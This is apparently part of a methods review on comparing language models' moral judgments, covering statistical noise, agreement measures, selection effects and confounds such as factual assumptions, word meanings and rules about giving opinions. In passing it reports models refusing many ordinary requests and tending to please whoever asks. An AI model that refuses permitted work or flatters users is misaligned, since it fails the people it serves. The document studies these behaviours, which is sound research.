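Setting the temperature to zero reduces answer noise but can increase the variance between questions. In an example from Miller, where the probability of a "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, that variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

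Question noise matters only if the claim extends beyond the 50 dilemmas tested. For a claim about those dilemmas alone, only answer noise counts, so the standard error in the example falls to 0.014 and the difference of 0.05 is 3.5 standard errors. The same data are therefore strong evidence that the models differ on these dilemmas in these forms, but almost no evidence that they would differ on a new set. A claim about new dilemmas also needs some care, because Miller's method treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, while researchers often choose moral dilemmas because they are famous or difficult.

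Miller also gives a formula for planning a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, a researcher needs

$$N \approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_a/K}{\delta^2}$$

With a question variance of 0.09 and unlimited runs, a study needs about 280 dilemmas to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, a study with 18 dilemmas, as in Huang's main analysis, could reliably detect only average differences of about 20 points or more. This limit does not apply to claims about the 18 dilemmas themselves.

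### Comparing a model with itself

Formulas can be wrong if their assumptions fail, so it helps to test the whole procedure on a case with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this with a null comparison. Kaplan designed the measurements to detect changes in a model after further training, but the design also suits comparisons between different models.

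Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer three sets of questions twice, then compared the two samples from each configuration. Two of the sets contain 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of every question, and the third contains 35 questions with no paraphrases. To calculate confidence intervals, Kaplan repeatedly drew questions at random from the original set, keeping each question's paraphrases together. The true difference is zero because both samples come from the same configuration. A 95% interval should therefore exclude zero about 5% of the time, or for about 2 of the 40 configurations. It did so for 2 configurations on the first set, 1 on the second and none on the third. If it had done so for 10, the intervals would have been too narrow.

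Correlation between the paraphrases as much as tripled the variance of some comparisons, so they could not be treated as independent evidence. With 30 questions, the smallest difference the method could reliably detect ranged from about 3 percentage points, when a model nearly always gave the same kind of answer, to 11 points, when its answers were more divided. The language model that classified the replies contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

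A null comparison cannot reveal a bias that affects two models differently. If a classifier mistakes one model's cautious tone for disapproval, it does so in both samples from that model, and the difference between them is still zero. Kaplan argues that a classifier's errors cancel when it judges a model before and after a change. They are less likely to cancel between models from different companies, which may write in different styles.

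The null comparison must also include the kinds of variation that affect the real comparison. If both samples use the same forms, the null comparison can't measure form effects. A stricter version would randomly split a set of equivalent forms and compare the model's answers on the two halves. Hardware also matters, since Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

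### When no difference appears

A non-significant result does not show that two models agree. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation cannot detect anything. To support a claim of agreement, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin $m$ that they consider unimportant. They run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above $+m$ and the other to rule out one below $-m$. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

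Two of Kaplan's comparisons found no significant difference, but only one shows that the models are equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points. Two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differed by −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so any difference larger than 2.9 points is unlikely. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed by −2.2 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2, so the difference may or may not be within 5 points.

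Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the results, so that they can't pick one to suit the results. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) fixed a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in advance. Kaplan acknowledges that the later study did not fix its 5-point margin beforehand.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean. It found significant gaps between the languages for four models, but none of the gaps exceeded 4.8 percentage points, well within the study's margin of 10.

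Equivalence on average does not establish that two models agree morally, because differences in opposite directions on individual dilemmas can cancel out. A claim of agreement needs an equivalence margin for each dilemma or an upper limit on the typical size of the gap, regardless of its direction.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report agreement instead of a difference. Raw agreement is the share of dilemmas on which two models give the same verdict. Some of it would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

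$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its overall rate of "yes" answers but distributed them among the dilemmas at random. Suppose two models agree on 90 of 100 dilemmas. Kappa is 0.80 if each model answers "yes" to half of the dilemmas ($p_e = 0.50$), but 0.44 if each answers "yes" to 90% of them ($p_e = 0.82$).

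Kappa can be low even when two models agree on nearly every item. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox and cites a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two models that classified the same texts agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.60 because one category was rare. A low kappa on a set of easy dilemmas may therefore mean only that nearly all the verdicts were the same. Readers need the raw agreement and the rate of each verdict to interpret kappa.

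Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of models and allows for missing verdicts:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When every model gives a yes-or-no verdict on every dilemma, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same dilemma that disagree. $D_e$ is the share that would disagree if the researcher pooled all the verdicts and paired them at random. Alpha also falls when one verdict dominates, as *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) notes about its own labels.

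Random variation lowers all of these measures. Suppose a model endorses half of the acts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If two copies of it are each asked once about every act, they agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.64. So another model whose kappa with this one is 0.64 could have exactly the same stances. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), by contrast, five models agreed less with one another than each did with itself.

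### Correcting a correlation for unreliable verdicts

When each model has a numerical stance on every dilemma, researchers can correlate the two sets of stances. Noise weakens the correlation, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

The observed correlation between the models is $r_{xy}$, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of their stances. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, which cannot be expected to correlate above 0.85 even if they reflect the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.60 would become 0.71 after correction.

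To estimate reliability, a researcher can split a model's answers into two halves and correlate them. Each half contains only half the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation $h$ upwards to $2h/(1+h)$. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to check whether noise could explain why irrelevant text affected different models on different questions. On one benchmark, noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.30 between models to no less than 0.22. The observed correlations were near zero, so the models did react to different questions.

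The same reasoning applies to the 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, where GPT-4 and three other models correlated at no more than 0.28 with a second group of models. Noise could have reduced a perfect correlation to that level only if the models' reliabilities averaged about 0.28 or less. Reliabilities that low are unlikely because the survey collected 60 replies per dilemma and the comparison included only the more consistent models, but form effects could still have lowered the correlations.

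The correction depends on how the researcher splits the data. If both halves contain the same forms, a model's reactions to those forms count as reliable. The reliability estimate is then too high and the correction too small, and the remaining shortfall looks like moral disagreement. Shared habits can instead make two models look more alike than they are. If both favour the last option, and the order of the options is not balanced within each dilemma, their answers will correlate even if their stances do not.

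When reliability is low, the correction also magnifies errors. If both reliabilities are 0.30, an observed correlation of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10 becomes 1.00 with a standard error of at least 0.33. A corrected value well above 1 suggests that one of the assumptions is false. A corrected correlation, like Kendall's tau, still ignores differences in overall approval.

### Madur's 21 disputed scenarios

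*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) shows how the choice of dilemmas can determine how much agreement a study measures. Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They included 15 trolley problems, 25 cases based on moral foundations, ten contemporary dilemmas, ten scenarios in two wordings each, and ten with three versions of the people involved. Each model answered every scenario three times in an "instant" mode, with little or no reasoning, and three times in a "thinking" mode, using the same prompt template throughout. Madur used the majority verdict, permissible or not, from each set of three answers.

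Overall agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.78 in instant mode (95% interval 0.70 to 0.86) and 0.79 in thinking mode. Thinking changed 1% of the verdicts for Claude and Gemini and 6 to 9% for the other three. It more often changed the ethical theory the models cited for their verdicts, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. Comparisons between models in thinking mode are harder to interpret because average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

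Madur then separated the 79 scenarios on which all five models gave the same instant verdict from the 21 on which at least one differed. On those 21, alpha was 0.08, close to chance. In the abstract, Madur presents this as disagreement concentrated in a few scenarios, but later concedes that the contrast with the other 79 follows from how the groups were defined.

The selection also limits how high alpha can be within the disputed group. Five models form ten pairs. If one model dissents, six pairs agree, and if the split is three to two, four pairs agree. With the unanimous scenarios left out, at most six of the ten pairs can agree on any scenario. Even if all 21 scenarios had a single dissenter, alpha could not have exceeded about 0.21. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed, which implies that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter. Describing agreement on these scenarios as near chance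 makes the models sound more divided than they were.

In thinking mode, the average number of agreeing pairs on the same 21 scenarios rose to 6.7, and alpha rose to 0.23. Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. Madur calls the effect suggestive. A test of the paired counts gave a p-value of 0.026, which would not be significant after correction for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study, and the 95% interval for the change in alpha ran from −0.05 to +0.36. Three of the scenarios were versions of one case, but treating them as a cluster changed little.

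Some of this rise could be regression to the mean, the tendency of results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. Suppose that on some scenario each of five models has an independent 80% chance of judging the act permissible. On average, 6.8 of the ten pairs of models will agree, but when the verdicts are not unanimous, the average is 5.2. A researcher who selects the non-unanimous results and asks the models again will see average agreement rise from 5.2 to 6.8 pairs, although no model has changed.

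Madur's verdicts were steadier than that, with the three runs in every configuration differing on no more than seven of the 100 scenarios. Random variation between runs therefore probably explains only part of the rise. But if each mode also produces a few dissents that the other doesn't, scenarios chosen for their dissents in one mode will look less disputed in the other. Consistent with this, four of the 79 unanimous scenarios gained a dissenter in thinking mode. Across all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1. Measuring the 21 scenarios again in instant mode would show how much agreement rises without extra reasoning.

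Madur's list of 21 disputed scenarios allows a small test of whether disagreements persist when a scenario is reworded. Ten scenarios had two wordings, and two of these are on the list, one about a friend's fraud and one about a transplant. Each is listed in only one wording, which means that all five models agreed on the other. Ten scenarios are too few to estimate how many of the other disagreements would also disappear under a new wording.

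### Finding disputes and confirming them

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics of selection, uses the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. The simplest remedy is to divide the data. A researcher with 20 equivalent forms of each dilemma could use ten to find the dilemmas on which two models seem to disagree, then estimate the gaps from the other ten alone. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of a model's internal activity, divides its data this way. It chooses the best of 1,089 locations using three prompt templates, then scores that location on a fourth.

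Splitting the runs of a single prompt form into two sets would remove selection effects due to random variation, but a disagreement caused by the form would appear in both sets. The second set should therefore use different wordings and response formats, and each set should balance the order of the options and the direction of the question.

Testing many dilemmas increases the number of false positives. If no models differ, 1,000 tests at the 5% level will still produce about 50 significant results. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 dilemmas takes 4,500 tests.

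Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the models' overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have detected more of the gaps.

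With 1,000 tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00005, which few moral studies have enough data to reach. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. If the 80th smallest of 1,000 p-values is at most 0.004 (0.05 × 80/1,000), the researcher can report at least 80 disagreements and expect no more than about 5% of them to be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a search for disputed dilemmas, while Holm's method is better for claiming that two models disagree about a particular dilemma.

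Retesting differences on a separate set of forms also removes most false positives. If 50 differences arose by chance in the first set, only two or three would be significant at the 5% level in the second, and about half of those would point in the opposite direction.

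## Stable differences that are not moral disagreements

A difference between two models can persist across new runs and new forms of the question, and pass a statistical test, without being a moral disagreement. Those checks show that the models really answer differently, but not why.

In an invented dilemma, a man with dementia asks every evening when his wife, who died two years ago, will be home. His daughter replies, "She isn't here at the moment", which is true but lets him go on believing that she is alive. If model A endorses this reply in 90% of runs and model B in 20%, whatever the form of the question, the models may disagree about what the daughter owes her father. But an equally stable gap could arise because they assume different facts about his illness, use a word such as "lie" differently, answer different questions about the reply, or follow different rules about giving an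 opinion.

Philosophers sort human disagreements in a similar way because the debate over whether morality is objective depends partly on how disagreements are classified. *Moral Disagreement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) describes how moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, argue that many disagreements are only apparent or come from ignorance, bias or too little reflection. A *factual disagreement* comes from different beliefs about non-moral facts, and a *verbal disagreement* comes from different uses of a word. A *fundamental disagreement* is a genuine moral disagreement that would remain even if everyone were informed, rational and impartial. Philosophers have not agreed on a full list of the shortcomings to correct first, so a researcher can call a disagreement fundamental only relative to the corrections made.

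### Different assumptions about the facts

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when they cannot both get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of a union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them. They may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. Stevenson thought the ethical issue would remain if they settled those facts but still had different aims, and would end if they came to share an aim, even with some of the facts still in dispute.

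Stevenson concluded that moral disagreement is essentially disagreement in attitude, whereas a realist would call it a conflict between moral beliefs. Researchers who compare models don't have to settle this, because on either view they first need to remove any disagreement about the non-moral facts.

The dementia case leaves out how the father would react to the truth. Let $p$ be a model's estimate of the probability that he would forget the answer and grieve again each evening. Let $t$ be the threshold that $p$ must exceed for the model to endorse the daughter's reply. The estimate $p$ is a factual belief, while $t$ reflects how heavily the model weighs honesty against distress. The table shows three hypothetical pairs of models.

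| What differs | Model A | Model B | Verdicts on the original case | Verdicts if the prompt sets $p$ at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate | $p = 0.8$, $t = 0.5$ | $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.5$ | A endorses, B rejects | Both endorse |
| Only the threshold | $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.4$ | $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ | A endorses, B rejects | A endorses, B rejects |
| Both | $p = 0.9$, $t = 0.7$ | $p = 0.4$, $t = 0.2$ | Both endorse | A rejects, B endorses |

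Stating the probability in the prompt removes the factual disagreement in the top row and leaves the moral one in the middle row. In the bottom row, it exposes a moral difference that did not show in the original verdicts. A single stated value is not enough, because every model in the table would endorse the reply if the prompt set $p$ at 0.9. Researchers need to vary $p$ and find the point at which each model changes its verdict. Each value creates a separate dilemma with different facts, so they should compare the models at the same value.

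They can also ask each model for its own estimate, preferably in a separate conversation so that it doesn't adjust the estimate to fit an earlier verdict. If A and B give very different estimates but switch verdicts at the same stated probability, their disagreement was factual. If they switch at different probabilities, the difference may still come from other facts the prompt leaves unstated. Model B might assume, for example, that the father will eventually discover the truth and stop trusting his daughter. The prompt has to specify whether this happens, and a follow-up question can check that the model accepted what it was told.

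In the 1950s, Richard Brandt looked for the same kind of explanation for moral differences between people. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich, 2005) explains that anthropologists had described societies with very different moral outlooks, but often gave little indication of how much of the difference came from factual beliefs. Brandt studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest, whose children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that they soon died. One informant said that nobody objected. Brandt found that the Hopi did not believe animals were insensitive to pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife. They apparently saw animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. Brandt concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", but warned that ethnography rarely supports confident conclusions.

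In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias similarly argued that factual beliefs did not readily explain a moral difference between Chinese students and American students of European descent. They relied on an unpublished experiment that Fitzpatrick (2014) describes in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. The students read about town authorities who frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, and the Chinese students that it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

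Their design is a good model for comparing language models, but the evidence is limited. A non-significant difference does not establish that the groups held the same factual beliefs. Almost everyone would also answer "yes" to the two questions that Fitzpatrick describes. A more revealing question would be how likely the town was to discover that the man was innocent, because people could reasonably disagree about that and their answer could affect their verdict.

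Philosophers dispute how much human moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. The realist Richard Boyd expected agreement on non-moral issues to eliminate almost all ordinary moral disagreement, while Smyth (2021) argues that factual ignorance almost always fails to explain the kind of disagreement that should worry realists. The question seems to be open for language models, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested if different factual estimates explain why two models reach different verdicts. The trolley prompt that Himmelreich reused asked for the number of deaths as well as a verdict, but models are unlikely to disagree about that number because it is the best-known fact about the problem.

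Models' stated reasons are only a partial substitute for this test. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared the values that people and models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on real dilemmas, and found that the models drew on a narrower set. But two models could both cite honesty and compassion in the dementia case and still make different assumptions about the father's memory, so researchers have to ask about those assumptions directly.

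### A word used in two ways

Suppose the researcher asks whether the daughter lied, and A answers "no" while B answers "yes". A may count a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, while B counts anything said to mislead. The models could agree about what the daughter did and whether she should have done it, and still give opposite answers.

Chalmers discusses a similar case in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Two people agree that Sue said something false that she did not believe to be false, and agree about the moral status of what she said. One of them thinks any false statement is a lie, so he says that she lied. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of a term.

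Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute is verbal by barring the contested word. The parties then look for a claim that they can state without the word, that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a claim is part of the dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence. If the parties find such a claim, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably is.

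In the dementia case, a researcher would ask three questions that avoid "lie" and related words such as "dishonest". Did the daughter say anything she believed to be false? Did she intend her father to go on believing that his wife was alive? Was it acceptable to answer him with that intention? If A and B agree on all three, they disagreed only about what "lie" means. If they disagree only on the last, they have a moral disagreement that the word "lie" was obscuring.

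Chalmers also suggests replacing a contested word with numbered versions. A researcher could define lie₁ in the prompt as saying something one believes to be false and lie₂ as saying anything in order to mislead, then ask whether the daughter did each and whether it was acceptable. This can also uncover false agreement. Two models might both answer that lying to the father would be wrong, while only one classifies the daughter's reply as a lie.

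The test is harder to apply to words that both describe and evaluate, which philosophers call "thick" terms. Doris and Stich give the example of "insult". If a researcher replaces "betrayed her friend" with "reported her friend to the police", the new wording no longer implies that she broke a trust. If two models then agree, they may have been using "betrayed" differently, or they may have disagreed about the importance of trust, which is no longer in the prompt. The replacement has to keep the relevant facts, for example by adding that she had promised to say nothing.

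Some words may be too basic to replace. Chalmers imagines a Kantian, who judges acts by moral rules, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results, arguing about which acts are right. If they can't use "right", they will argue about what people "ought" to do, and if they can't use "ought" either, they may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks that they still disagree about something real and only lack the words to express it, but he concedes that there is no conclusive argument for treating some concepts as more basic than others. In practice, researchers can replace "lie" or "murder" but need to keep at least one general moral term, such as "acceptable". They can then check whether each model's use of that term fits its other answers, as Huang did by comparing ratings with free-text decisions.

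In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that agreement between pairs of models barely changed under rewrites that replaced the label "asshole" with "At_Fault". If the models had disagreed mostly about what makes someone an "asshole", these rewrites should have brought their verdicts much closer together. The result is some evidence that the disagreement is not mainly verbal, but it is not decisive, because the rewrites changed other things too and models may also differ over what "at fault" means.

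A dilemma's vocabulary may also affect models' verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral vocabulary in a scenario predicted the verdicts, in a pattern that varied by language. This does not show that the words caused the verdicts, since scenarios with more words about harm may simply describe more harmful acts. Testing for an effect would require changing the words while keeping the events the same.

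Researchers need good evidence to dismiss a disagreement as verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that the burden of proof is heavy in philosophy, where people usually state their views with care. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" has not explained its terms, so researchers have more reason to check whether a disagreement is verbal. A verbal difference can matter to users even when it isn't a moral disagreement. The daughter may feel very differently about her reply if a model calls it a lie.

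### Advice, permission and duty

Models A and B might both judge that the daughter is morally permitted to give her misleading reply and also to tell her father the truth. If the researcher asks what she should do, A could recommend the misleading reply and B the truth without contradicting each other. B might recommend the truth because it predicts that she would regret misleading him, without judging that it would wrong him.

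The researcher can separate these questions by asking individually whether each option is permissible. An act is a duty if doing anything else would be impermissible, so when there are only two options, the answers also imply whether either one is a duty.

| May she give the misleading reply? | May she tell the truth? | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | She has no duty to do either |
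| Yes | No | She has a duty to give the misleading reply |
| No | Yes | She has a duty to tell the truth |
| No | No | Neither option is acceptable |

If both models are in the top row, different advice does not show that they disagree about right and wrong. If A is in the top row and B is in the third, they disagree about whether the misleading reply is permissible, even if both advise telling the truth. Asking directly about duty as well helps check whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that says the daughter must tell the truth, but also that she may mislead her father, has not given a clear answer to either question.

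Himmelreich's footbridge data show that the wording of the question matters in practice, since GPT-4o-mini usually called pushing permissible but almost never recommended it.

A similar problem affects a well-known study of people. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent letters to American employers from a fictitious job applicant. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In another, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, but sympathy for the thief did not differ by region. Doris and colleagues take this as evidence of a moral disagreement about violence. Critics whom Fitzpatrick discusses reply that southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence.

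The objection is a good one against the letters, because a person can forgive an act without thinking it was permissible. It has less force against Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, in which white southerners were more likely than white northerners to call violent responses to various affronts "extremely justified." Even there, the groups may disagree about how justified violence is rather than whether it is ever permissible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Psychology*, Doris and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but do not accept it. This kind of dispute is easier to avoid with language models, because a researcher can ask the same model each question in a separate conversation.

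### Rules about giving an opinion

Model B might agree with Model A that the daughter's reply is acceptable but follow a rule against taking sides in a family's private decisions. When asked for a verdict, it might usually say that only she can decide. A scoring program that counts this as a failure to endorse the reply would report a large and stable gap between A and B, even though they agree about the case.

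Developers can train a model not to express opinions, or give it hidden instructions not to. The model may still lean towards one side. Röttger and colleagues' counts imply that in at least 17 of the 100 replies they read, the model said it could not express an opinion but still argued for one side.

If a developer publishes guidance on contested moral questions, researchers can check whether the developer tells the model to withhold an opinion. Such an instruction is evidence that the model's silence is due to policy, but a model may not follow it reliably. Researchers also need the version of the guidance that applied when they collected the answers, because a policy change between two rounds of testing could look like a change in moral judgment.

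A more direct control is to ask for a private judgment as well as advice. In one prompt, the model judges the daughter's reply for a research file that nobody in the family will see. In another, it answers the daughter. If A and B agree in the research file but respond differently to her, the difference probably lies in their rules about advising users. If they also disagree in the research file, those rules alone cannot explain the difference.

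The model still writes the research file for someone to read, so the file is not truly private. If the model's rule covers every expression of opinion, it may withhold its verdict there too. The new setting could also change the verdict, for example if the model treats the research prompt as a philosophical exercise. Researchers can therefore trust a clear private verdict more when the model gives the same one under several descriptions of the private setting. It is unclear whether anyone has published this comparison for moral dilemmas.

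Researchers can also vary who is asking. As Doris and Stich explain, Brandt thought that people should test their moral judgments against the attitudes they would have under ideal conditions, including impartiality. A model is not judging impartially if it approves of the misleading reply when the daughter asks but condemns it when her disapproving brother asks about the same events. Its answers may reflect a tendency to please the user. If B has this tendency and A does not, researchers who compare them only on the daughter's questions will mistake it for a difference in moral judgment.

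### Whether a rule of silence is a moral commitment

It may seem wrong to classify rules about giving opinions as non-moral, because developers can have moral reasons for them. One developer might want its model to stay neutral out of respect for users' independence, or because a system that advises very many people could have too much influence over what they believe. Another might think it is unkind to withhold a clear answer from someone in distress. Staying silent can also have moral consequences. If the daughter were about to do something terrible, a refusal to comment would be open to criticism.

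But a rule of silence does not have to rest on moral reasons. A company might adopt one to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, and a model trained to follow it would give the same replies. Even when the reasons are moral, they concern a different question. Two doctors can agree that assisted suicide is permissible and disagree about whether a doctor should say so to a patient. They disagree about the ethics of giving advice, so it would be a mistake to record this as a disagreement about assisted suicide.

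The objection is therefore right that models can disagree morally about when to speak, but a model that stays silent has still not given a judgment of the daughter's reply. Researchers can study when to speak as a separate dilemma. They can describe an adviser who privately approves of the reply, ask whether the adviser should tell the daughter so, and apply the same controls as for any other dilemma. If A consistently says yes under those controls and B consistently says no, the models disagree about whether the adviser should speak.

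The distinction becomes harder to maintain when a rule applies to only one side. Suppose that B tells the daughter when it disapproves of her plans but, when it approves, says that only she can decide. Users would then hear objections but never endorsements, which would push them towards one course of action. Researchers can detect this by comparing how often a model withholds its opinion on matched dilemmas in which its private verdicts favour opposite sides. If the rates are similar, the rule is at least neutral between the two sides, but if they differ widely, it favours one of them, whatever the model's private verdicts are.

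## Disagreements that survive the controls

Published comparisons of models' moral judgments measure different things, including which side a model takes, how firmly it holds that position, and how readily it changes its verdict when the circumstances change. They also differ in which of the controls they use. Their results may therefore not contradict one another, even though some report tens of thousands of disagreements and others almost none.

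### Disagreement in single replies

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, collected a very large number of apparent disagreements. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, along with versions slanted towards each side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The final set had over 300,000 distinct scenarios.

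Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed all 12 replies on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations of these placements. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

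The method uses one reply and one score per model for each scenario, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the scores mix lasting differences between models with random variation. Suppose all 12 models were copies of one model whose replies score 5 in 80% of runs and 1 in the rest. Their scores would still reach the study's threshold for high disagreement, a standard deviation of 1.5, at least 44% of the time. If each reply were equally likely to score 1 or 5, they would reach it more than 95% of the time. Real models may be much steadier than this, but one reply per model is not enough to tell.

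Selection makes the problem worse because Zhang and colleagues kept the scenarios with high disagreement scores, which would probably fall if the models answered again. Among similar scenarios, the procedure also favoured the one with the most disagreement, so it tended to discard those on which the models agreed. The 70,000 scenarios are better described as candidates for disagreement than as confirmed cases. Collecting a few more replies to a random sample of them would show in how many the disagreement persists.

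Across the 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios left after removing near-duplicates, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These broader patterns are harder to attribute to chance, because random variation should mostly average out over so many scenarios. Biased scoring is a more serious worry, because the scoring prompt labelled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The researchers also asked Claude 4 Opus to list the values that each model expressed distinctively, which encourages it to find contrasts.

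Many of the differences also concern whether to help a user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests in the high-disagreement set, and o3 refused outright more often than the other models. In one case, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed on whether to help with a synthetic biology study plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety filter on Opus, so the difference is weak evidence about either model's moral judgment.

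The study's often-quoted kappa of 0.42 measures agreement about rule compliance rather than moral agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. One reply was a refusal to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini judged that the rules allowed the refusal, but Claude disagreed. Two readers with the same moral views could disagree in this way about an ambiguous rule.

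### Differences in verdicts

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used stronger controls in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They gave 22 models 302 of the hard dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". Each model answered each dilemma 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. For 19 of the 22 models, the median rate of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 50%.

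The models still differed in how often they broke the rules. On a core set of 108 dilemmas, four OpenAI models chose the rule-breaking action 29% of the time on average, three Anthropic models 34% and the two largest DeepSeek models 43%. Each model gave 6,480 answers to these dilemmas, so random variation between runs contributes less than one percentage point to its rate. Non-answers are also unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, since most models failed to answer less than 5% of the time.

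Answering habits are a more plausible explanation. Favouring one answer position pulls a model's rate towards 50%, which can make a rule-following model look more willing to break rules. Only about 6% of dilemmas fell between 40% and 60%, both for the OpenAI models and for the two DeepSeek models, whereas a habit that dominated every form would put most dilemmas near 50%. A habit confined to one of the three forms could still account for about half of the gap. The rule-following action is also often a refusal to act, so part of the difference may be a preference for inaction.

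*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 50 medical cases, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Each model played an experienced physician and answered each case ten times in its own words. Twenty-five physicians also answered each case once.

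The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They labelled each option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0), and wrote $\Delta_{i,v}$ for the difference between the two options in case $i$ on value $v$. They then fitted the weights $w_v$ in

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

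where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the model recommended the first option. Finally, they converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight from the physicians as a group, but only 6.1 to 12.8% from GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

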